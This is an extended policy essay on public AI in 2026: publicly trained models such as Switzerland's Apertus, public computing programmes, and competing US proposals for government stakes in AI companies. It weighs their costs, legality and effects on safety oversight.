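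The developers describe Apertus 1.5 as comparable to other models of its size. But their technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), acknowledges that fully open models still trail models whose developers publish only the weights. One reason is that the team respects requests to leave material out of the training data. The team also has little feedback from users, though Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users of a private assistant called Lumo can now choose to share theirs. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the developers says the project is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

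Other governments have chosen different mixtures of models and computing.

| Project | What it offers | Published scale | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Switzerland | Model, data and methods | 70 billion parameters | In use, version 2.0 due in 2027 |
| ALIA, Spain | Models for Spain's languages | 40 billion parameters | First models published in 2025 |
| SEA-LION, Singapore | Models for Southeast Asian languages | S$70 million program | Several versions published |
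| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), United States | Computing and data for researchers | $2.6 billion proposed over six years | Pilot began in January 2024 |
| CalCompute, California | Computing | No budget in the founding law | Plan due by January 1, 2027 |
| AI gigafactories, European Union | Computing | €30 billion for seven sites | Bidding opened in July 2026 |

The cheapest way to get a capable model is to adapt an existing one, as Singapore does. Its team trained small models from scratch at first, but later versions mostly build on open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. One version builds on Apertus, which the team chose because it could see exactly what data Apertus was trained on.

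In the United States, private companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia contributed much of the computing for the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). Sitaraman and Pascal point out that the bill to make NAIRR permanent listed "public cloud providers" among its sources of computing. In the computer industry, a public cloud is one that any customer can rent, so the term includes commercial services such as Amazon's. California's CalCompute would be a cluster of computers, preferably at the University of California, but the 2025 law that created it made even its planning conditional on later funding.

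Europe's plan is by far the largest. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 advanced chips and about four times the power of an existing European AI center. The EU has 19 of these centers, and seven gigafactories would add the equivalent of 28 more. Private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion of the plan's €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that only about €1 billion was firmly committed and that the chips would be American. Companies will bid to build the sites, so the plan is partly a subsidy. How public the gigafactories are will depend on who can use the chips and at what price.

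Thirty billion euros is about $34 billion. Anthropic alone had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November 2026. The comparison is rough because those commitments run for years and include more than construction. But Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Google alone covers up to a million chips, while the seven European sites together would have at least 700,000.

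### Does a public model have to match the best ones?

The TVA could threaten private electricity companies because its kilowatt-hours were as good as theirs. AI models differ in quality, so a private developer can charge more than the public price, up to a limit:

highest private price = public price + extra value of the private model to the customer.

Suppose a public model translates a batch of forms for $2, and a better private model would save the customer $1 in corrections. The private developer can then charge at most $3. But if a bank needs to find a flaw in its software that the public model cannot find, the public model's price does not matter to the bank.

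A public model can therefore hold down prices for ordinary work without matching the frontier. But Vincent and colleagues warn that public AI may become irrelevant if it is not competitive with the alternatives. Apertus competes with Kimi and other free models that are much closer to the frontier and already limit what closed developers can charge. It adds pressure on prices mainly where customers need to know what is in the training data or do not trust a Chinese developer.

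Staying closer to the frontier would cost much more. If leading runs double in cost every eight months while matching a given model becomes half as expensive, as Goldstein and Salib's figures suggest, then for a developer L months behind,

cost = (cost of a leading run today) ÷ 2^(L/4).

| Months behind | Cost if a leading run costs $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 4 | $500 million |
| 8 | $250 million |
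| 12 | $125 million |
| 24 | $16 million |

These figures exclude salaries and experiments, but they match Apertus's roughly $30 million of computing and two-year delay fairly closely. They also imply that a developer with a fixed budget falls another six months behind every year. The gap may grow more slowly, since Kaplan says outsiders usually overestimate the computation behind Claude models. Even so, a government that funded a model and then held its budget steady would soon have a model that few people wanted.

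A public service that runs other developers' models avoids most of this cost. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) describes one that offers Apertus to anyone, and CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing center, announced another, for academics, that also offers other models. A service running Kimi could be three months behind the frontier without a training budget. It would also compete in cloud computing, where a few companies have more control over prices than model developers do.

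Suppose a cloud company charges $3 an hour for a chip that costs $2 an hour to buy and run. A public data center that charged $2 would pressure the company to cut its $1 profit, but would not reduce Nvidia's profit, which is part of the $2. If the public data center had only enough chips to serve 2% of customers, the cloud company might choose to lose them and keep its price. This is a reason to prefer one large public data center to many small pilots.

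Such a service is vulnerable because it depends on private developers to keep publishing their models. They could stop, or a government could forbid it, as the US government considered doing in the summer of 2026. A public team that still knew how to train models would then be valuable, even if its own model had rarely been the best choice before.

Apertus could also help a regulator directly, because its developers publish how they trained it. The regulator could work out what the training cost, whereas private developers need not reveal their own training costs. As with the TVA, the regulator would have to allow for public subsidies, in this case free time on a supercomputer.

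### What public AI can do about private models' safety

A public option can bring people who have trained AI models into government. They would know what to ask when a developer says that a model is safe, and they could run their own tests. However, a public option cannot stop a private company from releasing a dangerous model.

Safety research on a public model such as Apertus is of limited use, because some dangerous abilities may appear first in much stronger models. Public computing may help more, since outside researchers could use it to study the best open-weight models. They can study closed models only if the developer cooperates or a law requires access. Lockwood therefore thinks the government should build trust with the companies instead of training rival models. Amodei's proposal to put evaluators inside AI companies would provide access without a public model, though the evaluators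 would still need expertise that public projects could build.

Sitaraman and Pascal go further, saying that if AI becomes extremely dangerous, they want accountable public employees to encounter it first, in a classified facility. They cite the government's experience with nuclear weapons and disease samples. Lockwood replies that leading AI companies guard their secrets at least as carefully, and that nobody he knows in the industry plans to release such a system without controls. Neither side compares security records. Public employees could encounter such a system first only if the government took over a private laboratory or if their own laboratory were ahead of the private ones, and no current public budget comes close to paying for that lead.

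Public developers can also show that a safeguard or disclosure is practical. The EU requires developers to summarize their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) rated the Swiss summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave its general information only 48 for clarity. Private developers would find it harder to call such disclosure impossible if a university team with a small budget had managed it. But a good summary of training data does not show whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

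Openness can become dangerous as public models improve, and Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that transparency and safety can conflict. If a public model approached the frontier and anyone could download it, users could remove its safeguards. A government could keep the weights secret and offer the model only through a service, but researchers would then lose much of the access that was a reason to build it.

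## Public ownership of AI companies

Running a public model does not let a government stop a private company from training or releasing a dangerous one, but owning that company might. In the summer of 2026, Americans debated three proposals for the public to own some or all of the leading AI companies, one from Senator Bernie Sanders, one from OpenAI, and one from the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan E. Sanders.

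| | Senator Sanders's bill | OpenAI's offer | Schneier and Nathan Sanders's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Companies | All with over $200 million a year in AI revenue | OpenAI, and other leading developers if they agree | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Method | Tax payable in new shares | Donation | Takeover if investors abandon them |
| Control | Half the votes, plus board seats | Not specified | Complete |

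### What the senator's bill would take

The senator's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate) covers data centers, chips and advanced robots as well as models, so Nvidia and the large cloud companies would owe the tax too. It covers a model only if training took at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year.

Companies would have to issue the Treasury enough new shares for it to own 50% afterward. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. If it issued only 50, the Treasury would own 50 of 150 shares, or a third. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before.

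A company would owe more shares every time it issued stock to investors or employees, although the senator describes this as a one-time tax. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion after the first payment, with half belonging to the Treasury and half to private shareholders. It then raises $20 billion from new investors, which makes it worth $220 billion. The Treasury receives matching shares, so its half is now worth $110 billion. The new investors will insist on $20 billion worth of shares, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion instead of $100 billion. Every $2 the company raised would cost them $1. They would prefer that the company borrow, but more debt would make it more likely to fail.

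The bill would also give companies 90 days to separate AI from everything else they do, whereas AT&T had almost two years to give up its local telephone companies. No other kind of business could own any part of an AI company. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and it would apparently have to dispose of this stake, worth about $230 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation. Google would have to work out whether its search engine, which relies on AI models, is an AI business.

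A commission of seven would vote the Treasury's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would nominate the members, subject to the Senate's approval, from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Members could not own any stake in an AI company, or work for one for five years after leaving the commission. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has become more willing to let presidents dismiss the heads of agencies.

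The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. These goals can conflict, and the bill does not rank them. The public's directors could put any of these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it.

The moral argument for the bill is that AI companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of hundreds of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. Shares in the companies would repay the public, much as Alaska pays its residents from oil revenue. This is a reasonable argument for taxing model developers, but a weaker one for taking half of Nvidia, which does not need this material to design chips. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute also objects that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled,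 as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

### Where the dividend would come from

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. The payment figure is correct for a fund of that size, since the bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's average value each year. That would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans.

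The estimate depends on companies other than the famous AI developers. Valuing half of the industry at $7 trillion implies a total of $14 trillion. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $1 trillion each, a half stake in both would supply only $1 trillion of the fund, and most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and cloud businesses. The estimate also assumes that the tax would not lower these companies' valuations.

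The source of the cash is much less clear. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects companies' dividends to cover the payments, though he acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable. Because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the Treasury, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to provide $350 billion for the fund. By comparison, all the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

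The fund could raise cash by selling shares instead. Roll Call reports that it would not be allowed to, but the bill's text bars only payouts that would require a sale. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), the tax scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah points out that each sale would reduce the government's stake. If the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. After the first sale, it could no longer block a shareholder vote on its own.

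### OpenAI offers 5%

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a public stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). In June 2026, Altman met Senator Sanders and told him he supported a public stake in principle, but not at 50% (Euronews, 2026). A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5% of its shares.

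NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values the proposed stake at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of OpenAI in March. Under the proposal, other leading developers would also give 5% to a public fund like Alaska's. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part.

OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration about a government investment were at a very early stage in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), and the plan would probably need an act of Congress. Neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement by early December 2026.

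At the payout rate in the senator's bill, a 5% stake in OpenAI would pay each American about $6 a year. If every company included in the senator's $14 trillion estimate also contributed 5%, the payment would be about $100 a year. This could be a useful way to share the gains from AI if the companies grew enormously, but at current valuations it would not replace anyone's wages.

OpenAI might also gain from the gift. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, suspect that AI billionaires are open to a public stake because they expect government favors worth more than the shares. The timing gives this some support, since shortly before the July report the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. But Altman had proposed a stake more than a year before that dispute, so the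 dispute cannot have been the original motive.

### Control without ownership

The government restricted GPT-5.6 without owning any of OpenAI. Some writers on AI policy expect "soft nationalization" to work this way, with officials gradually gaining control of AI companies through contracts, export rules, security requirements and reviews of new models. R Street uses the same term for equity stakes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can confuse as much as it clarifies.

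Export controls also delayed some of Anthropic's Claude models until the company negotiated their release. In a separate dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to change its product to meet military demands. Two Cato Institute analysts argue in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) that the Pentagon could have canceled its contract and chosen another supplier instead.

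Soft control costs the government little, because the government rarely has to compensate shareholders for regulation. It can also begin immediately. But officials may use a power that Congress granted for one purpose to get something unrelated, and they can do so in private negotiations that voters never see. In 1918, by contrast, the federal government took control of the telephones under a congressional resolution, and a contract protected the owners.

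These powers are also better suited to stopping a sale than to directing research. A government can refuse an export license without knowing much about how a model works, but to make a company spend more on safety or abandon a risky experiment, it needs information the company may not have to provide.

### If investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic

Schneier and Nathan Sanders think that both companies may never be sustainably profitable. If investors come to agree, Schneier and Sanders want the government to take over the companies before they collapse and their users lose a valuable service. Researchers would receive civil-service pay, and executives and investors would get no "golden parachute".

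Investors had not given up on either company when this plan appeared in August 2026. Both had filed in June to go public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, but Schneier and Nathan Sanders pointed to falling Nvidia and SpaceX share prices as a sign that investors' mood was changing.

If a government bought both companies before any failure, at $1 trillion each, it would pay $90 billion a year in interest at a rate of 4.5%. That is 45% of the $200 billion that Schneier and Nathan Sanders give for the federal research and development budget. Britain priced its telegraphs at a multiple of one year's profit, but that formula would be a poor way to price companies that may never have steady profits. The government would also take on Anthropic's long-term spending commitments, most of them for computing.

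Anthropic will receive computing power in return for these commitments, so they differ from ordinary debts. But Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public laboratories to train fewer and smaller models, and a laboratory that did so under these commitments would be paying for computing it did not need.

It would be cheaper for the government to take over an AI company after it went bankrupt. American law lets a bankrupt company reject contracts it no longer wants, and its suppliers then have to claim damages alongside other creditors. In 2009, the federal government used bankruptcy to rescue General Motors. A new company, with the Treasury as its largest shareholder, took over the main business within six weeks. The government could act quickly because it was willing to lend when nobody else was. Britain has special administration for failing utilities, but the United States has no similar procedure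 for AI companies.

General Motors still had its factories after bankruptcy, but much of an AI company's value could leave with its employees. Schneier and Nathan Sanders accept that people who dislike civil-service pay can leave. That might work if the whole industry had collapsed and nobody was hiring, but if Google and Meta were still paying high salaries, the government could end up with outdated models and too few people who knew how to improve them.

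In June, Schneier and Nathan Sanders did not reject half-ownership outright but preferred other ways to reach the senator's goals, partly because owning shares would give the government an interest in the companies' profits. In August, they proposed full public ownership if investors abandoned the companies. The two positions are compatible if a public laboratory no longer has to make money. But their plan would charge users for computing and raise capital for new equipment, so the local owners would still care about revenue, as Birmingham's council did when it ran its gasworks for profit after buying out the shareholders.

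### Tax or confiscation?

Congress could force a sale of any of these companies if it paid just compensation, which courts usually set at market value. Half of OpenAI would have cost $426 billion at the March valuation. Under the senator's bill, the government would pay nothing because the bill treats the transfer as a tax. Drawing on the law professor Ilya Somin, Huddleston and DeHaven argue that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation whatever Congress calls it.

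They wrote eight days before the senator released the bill's text, which requires companies to issue new shares instead of handing over existing ones. This may help the bill in court, because the Treasury would not take any particular shareholder's property. But shareholders would lose just as much money. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers when it made them hand over part of their crop, even though they might later receive some of the proceeds. Opponents would argue that the government must compensate shareholders for the same reason.

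The bill's defenders can reply that courts have almost never treated a tax as a taking. In 1916 the Supreme Court held that a tax would violate the Fifth Amendment only if it was so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation. High rates alone have not met this test. From 1941 to 1976, the top federal estate tax rate was 77%, and heirs sometimes had to sell a family business to pay the tax.

The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the people would have to pay a tenth of the tax even if it had no AI companies, which would be unworkable. The bill tries to avoid this rule by taxing AI activity instead of property. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld a corporate tax on similar grounds, as a tax on doing business. But that tax was 1% of a company's income above a fixed amount, while the Sanders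 tax would depend entirely on a company's shares, so a court might see it as a tax on property. The outcome is hard to predict because Congress has never passed a tax quite like this one.

A voluntary gift like OpenAI's would avoid these problems, but Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that a gift is voluntary when the recipient can investigate the company, block its products and cancel its contracts.

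A president could not easily nationalize an AI company in an emergency without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ordered him to return them because no law had authorized the seizure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents require companies to put government orders first, but it does not transfer ownership. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act in the dispute with Anthropic. Another law lets the government take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, but the owner is entitled to compensation. It is unclear how these laws, which Congress wrote for factories and materials, would apply to retraining a model.

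### How governments have used their stakes

The US government received a golden share in U.S. Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share pays no dividends but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the 800 workers. The administration threatened a veto, and the company dropped the plan.

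A golden share can therefore be very effective even though it costs nothing and gives the government no financial interest in the company. The government had reviewed the sale on national security grounds, but it used its share to keep one plant busy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also wrote the critical history of AT&T's monopoly, expects officials to put similar pressure on what AI models may say. Supporters could answer that protecting the plant was among the agreed uses of the share and probably popular. Either way, how the share is used depends on the sitting president's priorities.

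Another R Street Institute essay uses Renault as its main example. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker from 15% to almost 20%. The larger stake let it defeat a resolution that would have denied it double votes as a long-term shareholder. The essay calls this a golden share, but France used ordinary shares, so even a passive minority stake can become active if the government buys more.

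The same essay blames Germany's stake in Deutsche Telekom for the country's slow broadband and contrasts it with Scandinavia's competitive markets. The comparison is weak because the Norwegian state owns more than half of Telenor and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia. If Scandinavia did better, it cannot be simply because its governments stayed out of telephone companies.

The US Treasury was a more restrained owner at General Motors. It acquired about 61% of the new company in 2009 but mostly left daily decisions to management. It sold its last shares in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. The government had always planned to sell its stake, whereas the Sanders fund would be permanent.

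### Innovation, staff and speech

Thierer argues that competition among many companies shows which technologies work, and that officials would replace this process with their own choices. Huddleston and DeHaven add that nobody could have picked the internet's winners in 1996. This is a good objection to a stake in OpenAI alone, because the government might favor OpenAI over smaller rivals. It applies less to the senator's bill, which would take the same share of every large company.

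The bill could discourage new companies in another way. A start-up would owe nothing until its AI revenue passed $200 million, and then it would have to give up half its shares. If it was worth $4 billion, its owners' holdings would fall to $2 billion. The owners might turn away customers to stay below the limit. Investors would expect the loss from the beginning and pay less for the start-up's shares. Congress could soften this by making the public's share rise gradually with revenue.

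AI companies also pay many of their employees partly in shares. Under the bill, a company that issued $1 billion of shares to employees would have to issue another $1 billion of shares to the Treasury, at the other shareholders' expense. Employees could avoid the rule by joining a small company or going abroad, but not by moving to another large American developer, which would also be covered.

Critics on the right worry most about speech. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, joked that he could almost support the senator's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public. But he warned that a government could use an AI it owned to rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Huddleston and DeHaven see a more immediate danger in part-ownership, which could give officials access to what people ask chatbots.

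Supporters can reply that the First Amendment limits governments but not private companies. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, had to respect free speech because the government had created it and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A fully nationalized AI company might also have to respect free speech, which would give its users a right they lack against a private company. But the rule might not apply if the government appointed only half the directors. A court could also treat a model's answers as the government's own speech, which the government may control.

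Competition between models is currently a practical safeguard, because users who distrust one can choose another. Under the senator's bill, a single commission would hold half the votes in every large American developer. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how those companies compete, but does not expressly forbid it to seek similar rules across them about what their models may say.

### Who could stop a training run?

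If the government owned all of an AI company, it could order the company to stop training a model. With half the votes, it could defeat a proposal but not pass one alone. Shareholders do not normally vote on training runs, which managers start within board-approved budgets. If only half the directors wanted to stop a run, the motion would fail and the run would continue. The public's directors would have more power over the next budget, or over a data center contract that needed the board's approval, because a tied vote would block it.

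OpenAI's structure complicates this. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a special share that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles do not define. The bill requires new shares in every class, so the Treasury might receive a special share of its own. The bill does not specify what would happen if the Treasury and the foundation then disagreed about whether a model was safe.

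Avi-Yonah favors a golden share because he thinks a public stake is valuable mainly for regulation rather than revenue. The share's terms could require the government's consent for certain decisions, such as training a model above a certain size, releasing a model or using it to build the next one. The government could then block those decisions without having to win a vote. A law could create the same veto over every developer, including those in which the government owned no shares.

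A halt at one company would also give its rivals time to overtake it. The commission could try to stop every large developer at once, but that might break the bill's rule against coordinating competitors, so Congress would need to add an exception for safety. Even with that exception, a shareholder vote in the United States would not bind Chinese developers.

Ownership could help more by providing information. A director can ask to see test results, accident reports and plans for unreleased models without waiting for a law that requires their publication. Amodei has proposed placing government evaluators inside the companies, and they could learn much of the same information without public ownership.

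Nathan Sanders and Schneier argue that public ownership would weaken the government's will to restrain AI companies, because it would want its shares to rise. The government already has some interest in their success, since it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. If a safety delay reduced a company's taxable profit by $10 billion, the government would lose $2.1 billion in revenue. Avi-Yonah cites a similar argument by the economist Dean Baker, who describes the tax as a kind of partnership.

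| Public stake | What the government loses |
|---|---|
| None | $2.1 billion |
| 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 50% | $6.1 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion |

By this measure, OpenAI's 5% would change the government's incentives only a little, while the senator's 50% would nearly triple the cost of caution. A dividend would make that cost visible to voters. If a pause reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10%, each American's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Alaska's experience suggests voters would notice. Governor Bill Walker cut the state's oil dividend in 2016, and Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising a larger one.

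Nathan Sanders and Schneier also cite Norway, where they say the state fund's oil investments have made the government reluctant to act on climate change. But the fund invests abroad, and much of the country's dependence on oil comes from a 78% tax on oil profits and from direct state ownership. Sanders and Schneier propose taxing data centers' energy use instead of taking shares in AI companies. That tax could create a similar dependence on AI, because revenue would fall whenever a safety rule reduced the use of AI.

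Ownership could also make politicians more cautious. Avi-Yonah notes that voters may blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm. Customers similarly blamed Postmaster General Burleson for higher telephone prices in 1919. But a small chance of disaster is easier to ignore than higher prices on every bill. An annual payment would probably influence politicians sooner than the fear of blame.

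Congress could reduce the conflict by having a fund hold nonvoting shares and pay the dividend, while a safety agency with no financial interest holds the veto. The agency's leaders would still depend on politicians who wanted the payments to continue, so they would need fixed terms, and the agency would need a budget that did not come from the fund. Under the senator's bill, however, the commission that votes on safety would also manage the fund, which would pay the commission's costs.
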